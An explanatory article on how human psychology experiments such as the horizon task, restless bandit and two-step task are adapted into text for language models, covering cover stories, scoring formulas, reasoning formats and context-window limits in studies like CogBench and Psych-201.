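# Adapting human psychology experiments for language models: fewer trials, new labels and limited context

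## How psychology experiments are run on people and on language models

Machine psychology is the study of language models using experiments that psychologists designed for people. A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Researchers give the model a gambling game, a memory test or a questionnaire, score its answers as they would a person's, and compare its results with people's. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) favour this approach partly because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so outsiders can use it on commercial models whose makers keep the inner workings secret.

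*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023), an early and influential study, treated an OpenAI model as a participant in a series of classic experiments. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) combined seven experiments into a battery, a set of tests given together to produce a profile of scores. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 models through 258 experiments from 100 published papers.

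Psychologists designed most of these experiments for people who sit at a screen and press keys, often under time pressure. Fernandez (2026) points out in *CogArena* that the usual translation into text leaves out both the visual interface and the time pressure. Researchers often change other details too, such as the number of rounds or the names of the options.

### A choice between two slot machines

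Suppose a person can play either of two slot machines, F and J, and wants to win as much money as possible. Each machine's payouts vary around a fixed average that the player does not know. Each play and its payout make up one trial. In general, a trial consists of a stimulus, a response and sometimes feedback. A run is one complete pass through the task. Psychologists call this design a two-armed bandit. It is a paradigm, meaning a standard experimental design that many studies reuse.

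The player's total winnings show how well the run went but much less about how the player approached it. One player may have deliberately tried both machines before settling on one, while another got lucky by sticking with the first machine that paid. A behavioural metric is a number that describes how someone did a task, as opposed to how well. The construct is the property the metric is meant to measure, here the tendency to explore. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so researchers have to infer it from the metric. Hagendorff and colleagues ask whether seeing behaviour Y reliably implies construct X, or whether something else could have produced Y.

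The horizon task, a version of the two-armed bandit, is designed to distinguish directed exploration, which is a search for information, from random exploration, which is noise in the choices. The experimenter sets the first four plays so that the player sees either each machine twice or one machine three times and the other once. The player then chooses freely, either once or six times, and knows in advance which it will be. Information about the less familiar machine is useless when only one choice is left, but may improve later choices when six are left. A player who picks the less familiar machine more often with six choices left than with one is therefore showing directed exploration. Experimenters measure random exploration in the games with two plays of each machine, where picking the machine with the lower average so far counts as a random exploratory choice.

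### What a language model works with

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. To produce the next token it computes a score for every token it knows and turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, then

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

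where the sum runs over all the tokens. Say that only two tokens are in play, "F" with a score of 2 and "J" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model picks F 73% of the time. At 0.5 it picks F 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. At 0, by convention, it always takes the token with the highest score.

Binz and Schulz set the temperature to 0 for most of their tests, and Coda-Forno and colleagues did so in all their experiments. This makes the answers repeatable in principle, so running an identical prompt again adds no information. Differences between runs have to come from the task, for example from freshly drawn payouts. Researchers cannot always set the temperature of newer models. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-5 was fixed at 1, and the researchers ran each model through the task 50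 times. Comparisons between old and new results therefore need to account for the difference between a single deterministic answer and an average over such runs.

Every adapted experiment also has to allow for the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, which ranged from about 2,000 to 100,000 for the models in the CogBench preprint. A person at the fifth trial remembers the first four, but a model does not by itself carry anything over from one call to the next, so the program that runs the experiment has to write the earlier choices and outcomes into the prompt as a trial history. If the model's choices then improve, this is called in-context learning, because the text in the prompt has changed the answers while the model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training, have stayed the same.

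### The trial loop

In CogBench's text version of the horizon task, the prompt opens with a cover story, the invented setting in which a task presents its choices. Here it is a visit to a casino with two slot machines. Four lines of history follow: machine J delivered 15 dollars, F 37, F 28 and J 11. The prompt then states the goal, to maximise the winnings in one additional round, and asks which machine to choose. It breaks off after the word "Machine", so that the natural next token is a letter. From there an experiment with several trials goes round in a loop:

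1. The program writes the task as a prompt, with the cover story, the rules, the trial history and a question.
2. The model continues the text. CogBench's standard set-up accepts a single token, such as "F".
3. The program reads the answer and computes the outcome, in this case by drawing a payout for machine F.
4. The program adds the choice and the payout to the trial history.
5. The longer prompt goes to the model, and the next trial begins.

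In the example, F has averaged 32.50 dollars and J has averaged 13 dollars over two plays each. With one round left, a player who wants to earn as much as possible should choose F. If the model answers "J", the analysis counts that as a random exploratory choice.

Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) write the same loop in symbols in *mini-psych-agent*. At step t, the model receives a context cₜ and produces text uₜ. The program parses the text into an action aₜ, which moves the task from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁, and then renders part of the new state as the next observation oₜ₊₁. An adaptation can go wrong if the program parses a clear answer into the wrong action. It can also go wrong if the observation leaves out something that people saw on the screen or includes something they did not see.

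A prompt with a trial history can also be used for a replay, in which researchers copy the record of a real person's run into the prompt and ask the model for that person's next choice. This allows a clean statistical comparison on each trial. But the program returns to the human record after every answer, so the model's own odd choices never affect later trials. Cao and colleagues give the example of a transcript that records a choice of option A where the model would almost certainly have chosen B. They instead built 25 tasks as closed loops, in which the model's own choices determine what comes next. A closed loop can produce histories that no human participant ever had, which leaves no direct human data for comparison. The researchers therefore trained a small neural network for each task on human runs and used it to estimate how likely a person would be to make the model's choice.

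### From GPT-3 to CogBench

Binz and Schulz began with twelve vignettes, short written problems from famous studies. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and its six errors were ones that people commonly make. This pattern did not hold when the problems were slightly edited. For example, one problem describes a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green. When asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. The original problems may also have been in its training data. So Binz and Schulz moved on to tasks for which a program generates new prompts, such as the horizon task.

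On that task GPT-3 outdid people. Its average regret, the gap between the expected payout of the best machine and that of the chosen one, was 2.72, against 3.24 for the human participants. To find out how it chose, Binz and Schulz took the first free choice in the games where one machine had appeared three times and the other once, and fitted this equation:

P(less familiar machine) = σ(w₁Δ + w₂h + w₃Δh + b)

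Δ is the less familiar machine's average payout so far minus the other's, and h is 1 if six choices remain and 0 if only one does. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and b is a constant. The weight w₂ is the behavioural metric for directed exploration. For example, if Δ is 0, b is −0.5 and w₂ is 1 (invented values), the chance of trying the less familiar machine is 38% with one choice left and 62% with six. People show a positive w₂, but GPT-3's was −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-3 still earned more than people did, so comparing winnings alone would not have revealed that it lacked the strategy the task was built to detect.

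Binz and Schulz ran 3,200 simulations of the horizon task with GPT-3 and described them as data from ten participants, but they were unsure whether GPT-3 should count as one participant or many. It is a single model, though it learned to imitate text written by many people.

CogBench turned this way of working into a standard battery. It yields ten behavioural metrics from its seven tasks, plus a separate performance score for six of them. The preprint covered 35 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many variants of Meta's LLaMA 2, and the version that Coda-Forno and colleagues published later in 2024 covered 40. To put such different measures on one scale, they set a random agent at 0 and the average person at 1:

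scaled score = (model − random) / (people − random)

Suppose random play picks the better machine 50% of the time, people pick it 80% of the time and a model picks it 65% of the time. The model's scaled score is (65 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 0.5. Higher is better for a performance score, but for a behavioural metric such as risk-taking, a score of 1 only means "like the average person", and 2 is not better than 1.

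The performance and behavioural scores often differed. GPT-4 and Claude 1 reached human level on five of the six performance scores, but none of the seven well-known models that Coda-Forno and colleagues singled out was human-like on most of the behavioural metrics. In the balloon task, where each puff of air earns a point and a burst loses them all, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and its chat version scored the same but took opposite approaches to risk. Those models are long out of date, but the battery is still in use. In *NeuReasoner*, Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026) ran all seven tasks on the newer Qwen3 models, with the same scale from random agent to average person.

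The table lists the changes that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe and the reasons they give. An empty cell means they report no change or give no reason.

| Task | What it measures | What changed for models | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Weight given to prior odds and to new evidence, in guessing which urn a ball came from | Comparison with each person's first trial only | People had training on the task; the interest was in default weighting, not learning |
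| Horizon task | Directed and random exploration | | |
| Restless bandit | Metacognition: how well stated confidence tracks correct choices, while the better machine keeps switching | 4 blocks of trials instead of 20; confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of a Likert scale (a row of graded options) | For the blocks: some models' limited context windows |
| Instrumental learning | Learning rate; optimism bias (learning more from good surprises than from bad ones) | Randomly drawn letters as machine names; a cover story about a gambler who visits casinos | For the letters: to avoid biases towards a given letter. For the story: similar tasks for people and models |
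| Two-step task | Model-basedness: using knowledge of where each first choice tends to lead | 20 rounds per run, following Binz and Schulz | |
| Temporal discounting | Preference for a smaller sum now over a larger one later | | |
| Balloon Analogue Risk Task | Risk-taking | Letters for balloon colours, shuffled at random; 10 balloons of each type instead of 15; a risk score that includes burst balloons | For the shuffling: biases towards certain letters. For the number: context limits. For the score: some models always inflate |

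All seven tasks are given to the model as plain text, so even where a cell is empty, people and models did not see the task in the same form. Most of the listed changes alter the task, but the new risk score changes the metric, and the entry for probabilistic reasoning concerns which human data to use.

### The human reference

The denominator of the scaled score is based on people who took the original experiment, whose average is set to 1, but the model took the adapted version. In the restless bandit, people played 400 trials and the models about 80. The formula doesn't show whether people would still average 1 on the shorter version. If they wouldn't, a model's score of 0.5 misstates how it compares with people on the same task.

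Adapting a task can also change which ability its scores reflect. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models on text versions of 13 paradigms, including digit span, in which people hear or see a string of digits and repeat it from memory. The models scored 0.750 when repeating nine digits in order, where people scored 0.327, but only 0.611 when repeating three digits backward, where people scored 0.961. Hou and colleagues do not treat these figures as estimates of memory capacity, because the digits stay in the prompt and the model can look back at them. The text version keeps the task's name and scoring rule, but it is closer to a test of copying and reversing text.

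One way to check whether an adapted task still measures the same thing is to run the adapted version on people too. Wu and colleagues generate the human experiment and the model's prompt from a single specification, and for 15 of their experiments they compared new human data with the original results. Few studies include such a check. For the rest, it is unclear whether a score on the adapted task means the same thing for a model as the original score does for people.

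## Turning a screen experiment into text

Most language-model versions of screen experiments consist entirely of sentences. In *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, Yax and Palminteri (2026) treat converting the screen version to text as a separate design problem. They use the term "umwelt" for the way a model perceives and interacts with the world, and argue that a model's umwelt determines which tasks researchers can meaningfully give it.

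### The horizon task, from screen to prompt

On the human player's screen, each game of the horizon task is a pair of columns, one for each slot machine. For the first four plays, the player has to press the key the experimenter has chosen. In the text version, the model reads the results of these forced plays in lines such as "Machine J delivered 15 dollars" and makes only the free choices itself. The number of choices left appears in the sentence that states the goal, for example "within one additional round". Both measures of exploration depend on the model using that number.

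The regression that found no directed exploration in GPT-3 uses only the games in which one machine has appeared three times and the other once. A second regression measures random exploration. It also looks at the first free choice, but in the games with two plays of each machine, where neither is less familiar:

P(machine J) = σ(v₁D + v₂h + v₃Dh + c)

Here D is J's average payout minus F's, h is again 1 if six choices remain and 0 if one does, and c is a constant. The weight v₁ measures how closely the choices follow the averages. If it is large, the player almost always takes the machine with the higher average. People choose more noisily when six choices remain, which gives them a negative v₃.

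In the casino example from CogBench, J has averaged 13 dollars and F 32.50, so D is −19.5. GPT-3's v₁ was 0.18, so with the other terms at zero, the equation gives a 3% chance of choosing J. If v₃ were −0.10 (an invented value), the chance would rise to 17% with six choices left. GPT-3's v₃ was −0.02, not significantly different from zero, which would raise the chance only to 4%. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 ignored the horizon, and they took its positive v₁ as a sign of at least rudimentary random exploration. But at a temperature of 0 the model picks tokens without randomness, so the apparent noise more likely came from something in the prompt that the regression leaves out, such as the order of the four payouts.

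GPT-3's lower average regret came from its early choices in the longer games. In games with one free choice, GPT-3 and people did equally well. In the longer games, GPT-3's first free choice was better than people's, but people improved more over the six choices and finished with slightly lower regret, though that final difference was not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if people gave up some money early on to learn about a machine and GPT-3 did not. Six choices may be too few for people to make up for those early losses. The result was not unique to GPT-3. Of the seven well-known models that Coda-Forno and colleagues singled out in 2024, all but Google's text-bison won more than people did, mostly without exploring as people do.

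### The cover story

An experimenter can replace slot machines with investment funds without changing the payouts. Binz and Schulz tested whether such details matter by running the horizon task in twelve versions, which combined two settings (a casino or investment funds), three currencies (dollars, euros or coins) and two pairs of option names (F and J, or 1 and 2). GPT-3 performed better than chance in all twelve and better than people in eleven. The setting had no significant effect on its performance, but it did affect how GPT-3 chose. In all three currencies, when the options were funds named F and J, GPT-3 shifted towards the fund it had seen more often, which is the opposite of directed exploration.

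Binz and Schulz suggest that caution could be a sensible response to the finance story because the stakes are higher. This doesn't fully explain the shift, because they report it only for the funds with letters, and high stakes should matter just as much when the funds are called 1 and 2. Whatever the cause, a researcher would have described GPT-3 as averse to the unknown after trying only the lettered funds, but not after trying only the casino.

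The two-step task worked better as text. In the usual story, the player picks a planet and a spaceship normally goes there but sometimes lands on another one. On either planet, the player trades with an alien for treasure. If a player who understands the odds picks planet X but lands on Y and finds treasure, they become less likely to pick X again, because picking Y is the better way to return to Y. If they find only junk on Y, they become more likely to stay with X. GPT-3 showed both effects.

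Binz and Schulz then turned the player into a musician who travels by magic carpet and performs for genies, with the same probabilities as before. GPT-3 again became less likely to repeat a choice after a rewarded accident. Its tendency to repeat a choice after an unrewarded accident was no longer significant (the p-value rose from 0.023 to 0.30), although the number of observations was almost the same. The evidence for that half of the pattern is therefore weaker than it seemed from the alien story alone, but only a direct comparison of the two versions could show whether the new story weakened the effect.

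The wording of the question can also matter. On 2,500 gambles described in words, GPT-3 chose better when the prompt contained a question than when it contained the request "Please select one of the following options". Some prompts also include advice. In CogBench's restless bandit, where the better of two machines keeps changing, every request for a choice comes with a reminder that the best rewards require exploring both machines. A model that switches often may be following this advice, so for a fair comparison, human participants should receive the same reminder equally often.

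### The written record

CogBench's instrumental learning task has 96 rounds, spread in mixed order over four casinos, each with its own pair of machines. By the last round, a model's prompt contains 95 exact outcomes, each with the casino and machine that produced it. In the usual screen version, a person sees each payout briefly and has to remember it, at least roughly, while playing the other pairs. The text version therefore demands much less memory. Converting the horizon task to text reduces the memory demand less, because only four payouts come before the first free choice.

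Less demand on memory can change what a behavioural metric means. The metric here is a learning rate, α, and the underlying formula updates the estimated value V of a machine after every payout:

new V = V + α × (payout − V)

If V is 0.5 and α is 0.3, a payout of 1 dollar raises V to 0.65. The player needs to remember only the latest V, so the formula plausibly describes someone who has forgotten the individual payouts. A model could instead count the wins listed in its prompt. Researchers can still fit a learning rate to its choices, but the rate would then describe how the model weighs the entries in a list. A low α could therefore come from quite different processes in a person and in a model.

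### Lines, paths and patterns

Converting a perception test to text can change it even more, because the test often depends on something being hard to see precisely. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine models the same tasks as text, as images, and as both together. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, and the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. In the text versions, the lines were made of typed characters and the path was described in words.

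To measure error, Ma and colleagues divided each model's typical error by that of a player who always gives the middle of the range. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the middle. Most models did better with text than with images on the two line tasks. If a line is 50 characters long and the marker is the 20th character, the position is 20/50, or 0.4, and a model that can count characters doesn't have to judge anything by eye. (Counting is harder than it sounds for a model whose tokens can span several characters.)

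On the path task, most models did worse with text, where they had to make sense of a long description, than with images. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was the exception, with an error of 0.01 in text and 0.2 in images. An exact description can turn the task into geometry. For example, if a path goes three steps east and then four north, its ends are √(3² + 4²) = 5 steps apart.

The text version can also remove the behaviour that psychologists want to study. When people judge sizes or distances, their answers drift towards the middle of the range they have seen. A standard explanation is that they combine an imprecise observation with an expectation based on earlier trials:

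estimate = k × observation + (1 − k) × expected value

The weight k is higher when the observation is more precise. If a marker is at 0.9, the expected value is 0.5 and k is 0.8, the estimate is 0.82. A model that reads the exact position from the text can set k to 1 and answer 0.9, which leaves no drift toward the expected value to measure. Ma and colleagues found consistently stronger evidence for this kind of weighting with images than with text. This difference is easy to miss in a table of accuracy scores, which shows only that the models do better on the text version.

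The fourth task, duration, existed only as text. The models read an extract from a meeting transcript and estimated how long the conversation had lasted. In classic experiments on time perception, people live through an interval and then judge its length, whereas estimating from a transcript depends more on knowing how fast people talk.

Models that accept images can take some perception tests in something close to their original form, but the question still has to be in words. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed models images of visual noise at many levels of contrast and asked whether there was a pattern. They fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each contrast c:

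P(yes) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

In this formula, α sets the position of the curve and β sets its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which the curve reaches 50%, and sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold. With α at 0.1 and β at 2, the threshold is about 0.083 and the sensitivity about 12. Repeating this for coarse and fine patterns gives a sensitivity curve, which the researchers compared with a standard human curve.

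None of the eight open models that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared matched the human curve in both shape and scale. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came closest in shape, with a correlation of 0.86, and LLaVA 1.5 came closest in scale. The researchers used 25 versions of the question, with changes such as "texture" for "pattern", and some models' answers to the same image changed considerably from one version to another. An estimate from a single wording may therefore reflect the wording as much as the model's vision.

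### One token, a probability or written reasoning

In CogBench's standard one-token format, the prompt supplies the start of the answer. In the probabilistic reasoning task, for example, the prompt ends with "0." and the model adds the decimals. These answers are easy to score, but the model can't write out any reasoning before answering.

One of CogBench's example problems shows how much work that can be. A wheel of fortune selects urn F with probability 0.6 and urn J with probability 0.4. F contains eight red balls and two blue ones, and J the reverse. Somebody draws a red ball. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from F is

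(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.86

A model limited to one token has to produce "86" straight away.

Researchers can also record how probable each answer was, in addition to the answer that came out. Binz and Schulz did this with pairs of gambles that are mathematically equivalent, one described in terms of gains and the other in terms of losses. Suppose that a model gives option F a probability of 0.8 under one description and 0.6 under the other (invented values). At a temperature of 0 it picks F both times, and the effect of the description is invisible. The log-odds ratio reveals it:

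ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.98

A value of 0 would mean the description made no difference. Using such contrasts, Binz and Schulz found three of the six human biases they looked for in GPT-3: sensitivity to framing, a preference for guaranteed outcomes, and a tendency to give extra weight to differences between small probabilities. The method works only if the model's provider reveals the token probabilities. It is also less reliable if the model puts most of its probability on other first words, such as "I" or "The", because little is then left for F and J.

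A third possibility is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried two ways of encouraging this. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model break the problem into smaller steps, and step-back prompting has it first identify the general concepts and principles involved. They tested both on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and averaged the changes from the standard one-token format:

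| Score | Chain-of-thought | Step-back |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in probabilistic reasoning | +9.01% | +3.10% |
| Model-basedness in the two-step task | +64.59% | +118.59% |

People combine planning with habit in the two-step task, so a higher model-basedness score isn't necessarily more human-like. GPT-4 already scored well above the human level when it answered with one token, and extra planning would move it further from people.

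The longer answers were also hard to handle. Coda-Forno and colleagues set a limit of 300 tokens and prescribed a format for the final answer. They asked for at most 100 words of reasoning with chain-of-thought prompting and at most 60 words for each of the two steps in step-back prompting. Some models ignored the word limit. Others began to produce chaotic text and were difficult to bring back to the task. The researchers tried the techniques on only five models and two scores, partly because these answers took extra work to process. Leaving out runs that go wrong can bias the results, because the remaining runs may overrepresent the problems on which a model reasons briefly and clearly.

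Researchers cannot switch off reasoning in some newer models. Ma and colleagues told all their models to return only a number and switched off reasoning where they could. With GPT-5 Mini they could only set it to the lowest level, and they attribute the model's near-perfect score on the text version of the path task to the remaining reasoning. Limiting such a model to a short visible answer doesn't recreate the conditions under which GPT-3 was tested. Reasoning also changes what token probabilities measure. If the reasoning ends with "so F is better", the probability of F in the final answer will be close to 1, however uncertain the model was at the start. Running the task many times and counting the choices gives a better idea of that uncertainty.

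Reasoning can make the comparison with people less fair, depending on the task. People have time to plan in the two-step task, so a model that works through its options may be a reasonable match for them. But people who judge a line by eye don't measure it first, so the lowest available reasoning setting is the closest match for such tasks. Comparing several settings on them can show how much of the score comes from explicit calculation.

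### Confidence on a scale from 0 to 1

In the restless bandit, players choose a machine and then say how confident they are that it was the better one. People answered on a Likert scale, and CogBench's models gave a number from 0 to 1 with two decimals. The prompt also supplies the start of this answer, "0.", so a model that only fills in the decimals can report 0.99 but not 1.

To compare players who use a scale differently, Coda-Forno and colleagues stretch each player's ratings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

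scaled confidence = (confidence − lowest reported) / (highest reported − lowest reported)

They then calculate a score for metacognition:

score = 1 − (accuracy − scaled confidence)²

Accuracy on a single trial is 1 if the player chose the better machine and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model's ratings range from 0.60 to 0.90, and its rating on one trial is 0.80. The scaled confidence is (0.80 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60), or about 0.67. The score is 0.89 if the choice was right and 0.56 if it was wrong. A person who has used all of a six-point scale and gives a 5 has a scaled confidence of (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8.

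Stretching the ratings removes differences that may matter. A model whose ratings are all between 0.90 and 0.92 reports almost the same confidence in every choice, yet the formula turns 0.90 into complete uncertainty and 0.92 into complete certainty. A correct answer rated 0.90 therefore scores 0. A single unusual rating can also shift the scaled values of all the others.

If a model reports the same confidence every time, the formula breaks down altogether, because the highest and lowest ratings are equal and the denominator is zero. This is a realistic possibility. The trial history includes all the model's earlier ratings, which makes it easy to repeat the last one. The researcher then has to decide what the scaled confidence should be, and the decision can determine the result. For a model that chooses correctly 80% of the time, the average score is:

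- 0.80 if the researcher sets scaled confidence to 1
- 0.75 if the researcher sets it to 0.5
- 0.20 if the researcher sets it to 0

In all three cases the ratings contain no information about which choices were right. Reporting the score as undefined and giving the constant rating would be clearer.

When scaled confidence is 1 on every trial, the average metacognition score equals the model's accuracy. A model that nearly always reports confidence at the top of its own range can therefore get a better metacognition score just by playing better. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models that did well on the restless bandit also showed more metacognition, but some of that connection may come from the scoring formula.

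### Psych-101 and Psych-201

Researchers have also converted completed human experiments into text. The *Psych-101* dataset contains transcripts from 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Double angle brackets mark each human choice. In one experiment, people see three objects assigned to the keys D, P and H and press the key for the odd one out. Researchers used the transcripts to train Centaur, a model that predicts human behaviour.

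Its successor is *Psych-201*, for which researchers from many institutions contributed transcripts. The instructions for contributors amount to a short manual for turning an experiment into text:

- Each transcript covers one participant's entire session, begins with the instructions and keeps the trials in their original order.
- It uses the original instructions and cover story if possible.
- It is at most 32,000 tokens long.
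- Double angle brackets enclose the human responses and nothing else.
- The names of the options vary at random from one participant to the next.
- The experiment must be translatable into language "without a major loss of information".

Contributors also submit the program that generates the transcripts from the original data, so that others can check the conversion.

In the manual's example, a player predicts which of two aliens, A or V, will win a contest. In the text of a typical trial, alien A scores 2.02 higher on one attribute and 3.36 higher on another, the person presses A, and A wins. The game has ten trials on each of 30 planets. In another transcript, people press E for an English word and R for a string that isn't one. One participant pressed R for "seaplane", and the transcript keeps the mistake because its purpose is to record what people did.

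The rule about loss of information leaves a lot to the contributor's judgement. The finished dataset includes brightness discrimination tests and the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink while ignoring the word it spells. A transcript can give the word and the colour, but a model that reads "the word RED in blue ink" doesn't have to suppress the habit of reading the word. The Stroop effect also appears largely as slower responses, and the manual puts reaction times in an optional field outside the transcript. Reviewers checked the submissions for obvious errors in formatting or programming, but that doesn't show that a transcript preserves the original difficulty.

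The final version contains 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses, as Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They used it for replays, to test how well models predict people. The score depends on the probability that a model gave to what each person did next:

score = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(response | everything before it)

N is the number of responses, and lower scores are better. If a model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to two responses, its score is (0.22 + 0.69)/2, or about 0.46. For a response with several tokens, the researchers first added up the tokens' logarithms. They set aside 10% of the participants in each dataset, up to a maximum of 100, and tested the models on them.

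Base models, which have only learned to predict text, did better on this test than versions with further training as assistants. Training for reasoning lowered performance slightly more on average than training to follow instructions (0.14 against 0.11 standard deviations). The models had to predict each response without writing any reasoning first, so this loss comes from the training itself. Predictions also got worse when Binz and colleagues put the same transcripts into the chat format that the assistant models normally use.

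CogBench had suggested the opposite. Across its ten behavioural metrics, models trained on human feedback were on average 11.7% closer to people. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Coda-Forno and colleagues summarised models' own choices and compared them with an average person, while Binz and colleagues scored how well models predicted individual human responses. The age of the models may matter too. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap between base and instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

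## Fitting an experiment into the context window

Coda-Forno and colleagues cut the restless bandit from 20 blocks (about 400 trials) to 4 (about 80) to fit it into some models' context windows. Each block lasts 18 to 22 trials, after which the better machine becomes the worse one.

### The token budget of the restless bandit

Each line of the trial history starts with the trial number, followed by text such as "You chose J with a reported confidence of 0.43. It rewarded 54 $." A line takes about 28 tokens, though the exact count depends on how a model splits up numbers. The ten words take about one token each, and the digits, punctuation and dollar sign take the rest. The instructions and the two questions (which machine, and how confident) add about 350 tokens to the prompt.

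After 400 trials, the history alone would fill 400 × 28 = 11,200 tokens. After 80 trials it fills 2,240. Coda-Forno and colleagues list the context windows of their 35 models, so we can estimate how far each could have got:

| Context window (tokens) | Number of models | Trials that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | about 60 |
| 4,000 | 10 | about 130 |
| 8,000 | 6 | about 270 |
| 16,000 to 100,000 | 17 | all 400 |

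Almost half the models, including Claude 1 and Claude 2, had room for the full human version, but all were tested on the short one so that the length would suit the smallest windows. Using a single design keeps the models comparable with one another, though models with large windows could have been compared more closely with people if they had been given the full version. By this estimate, even 80 trials are too many for the two smallest windows, which belong to versions of Falcon.

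Cutting the number of blocks from 20 to 4 changes the task as well as its length. The model goes through only 3 switches between machines, while people went through 19. The first block, which comes before any switch, also makes up a quarter of the short version but only a twentieth of the long one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a player chooses correctly 90% of the time in the first block and 70% of the time in every later block. The average is 75% over 4 blocks and 71% over 20, so the same player scores higher on the short version.

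Coda-Forno and colleagues ran the task ten times per model by default, which gives 30 switches in total. But every run starts from scratch, so the data can't show whether a player gets quicker at noticing the tenth or fifteenth switch. Fewer trials also make the score from each run less reliable.

### What a longer run costs

A history can fit into the window and still be expensive. The program sends the whole record again on every trial, so the early lines go through the model hundreds of times. If L is the number of tokens per line and n the number of trials, and we count the current trial as one more line, then

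total tokens = L × (1 + 2 + … + n) = L × n(n + 1)/2

For the restless bandit, this comes to about 2.2 million tokens for 400 trials and 91,000 for 80, so five times as many trials need about 25 times as many tokens. Asking for the choice and the confidence rating in separate calls doubles both totals. Ten runs for each of 35 models would then take about 1.6 billion tokens with 400 trials and 64 million with 80.

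Researchers who run a model on their own computers can avoid much of the repeated work by caching, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) used caching for the long dialogues in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. Even with caching, the history still has to fit into the window.

Cost limited the experiments that Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) could run for *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* They used a bandit task with five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The GPT-3.5 experiments took about 200,000 queries. GPT-4 was roughly ten times as expensive, so they tested it with fewer prompt designs and fewer runs. With 100 rounds per run, the rewards were too noisy to distinguish good performance from bad.

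Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for early signs of failure instead of adding rounds. One sign is a suffix failure, in which the player never picks the best button again after some round. They checked for this in the second half of each run, and GPT-4 with the most basic prompt failed this way in 5 out of 10 runs. A player who has abandoned the best button can't discover that it is the best, so extra rounds are unlikely to help. Measuring early signs of failure can therefore make up for some of the missing trials when the question is whether a player explores enough.

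Experiments of this size usually fit in current models' context windows. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models received the complete history of a 188-trial task. The 32,000-token limit for *Psych-201* transcripts is almost three times what the full restless bandit needs. But *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) names two reasoning models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, whose windows were too short for its bandit tasks.

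Written reasoning can use up even a large context window. If a model writes 100 words (about 130 tokens) before each choice and the program keeps them all, 400 trials of the restless bandit need about 63,000 tokens instead of 11,200. In the goal-selection study, the program left earlier reasoning out of the history. This saves space, but the model then sees its earlier choices without the reasoning it wrote for them.

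### Long histories and poorer answers

A model may also use a long history less well than a short one. De Langis and colleagues gave six open models a text version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. The player has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 trials. Over 102 trials in a single conversation, all six models became less accurate. For Qwen2-72B, the correlation between accuracy and position in the conversation was −0.43. No model averaged more than 44% correct, while people typically get 70 to 80%.

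Length may not be the only cause of the drop. Each time the rule changes, earlier feedback becomes misleading, and the model's own mistakes build up in the history. A researcher could test the effect of length alone by giving the model a long history with correct answers and a single rule. The six models date from 2024, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones.

The restless bandit has the same feature. In the last block, up to a quarter of the lines come from the current block in the 80-trial version, but at most a twentieth do in the 400-trial version. A model that weighs all the lines equally would therefore do worse in the long version, even with an unlimited context window. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* reports a related problem. The models it tested used the record of past rewards well in small tasks but performed worse in moderately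 sized ones. Reasoning models did better but tended to be slow or expensive.

### Shortening the record instead of the task

The simplest way to save tokens is to write shorter lines. CogBench's instrumental learning task kept all 96 trials. Its history lines, such as "Machine Q in Casino 4 delivered 0.0 dollars", take about 15 tokens each, so the complete record needs about 1,400. If each line of the restless bandit's history gave just the trial number, machine, confidence and payout, it might take 12 tokens, and 400 trials would need 4,800. The full history would then have fit in the context window of the 8,000-token models. A researcher would still have to check that the models perform as well with the terse list as with full sentences.

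A sliding window keeps only the most recent trials in the prompt. If it kept the last 40 trials of the restless bandit, no prompt would exceed about 1,500 tokens, so all 35 models could have played 400 trials and encountered all 19 switches. The total number of tokens would also fall from 2.2 million to about 430,000, because the prompts would stop growing after trial 40.

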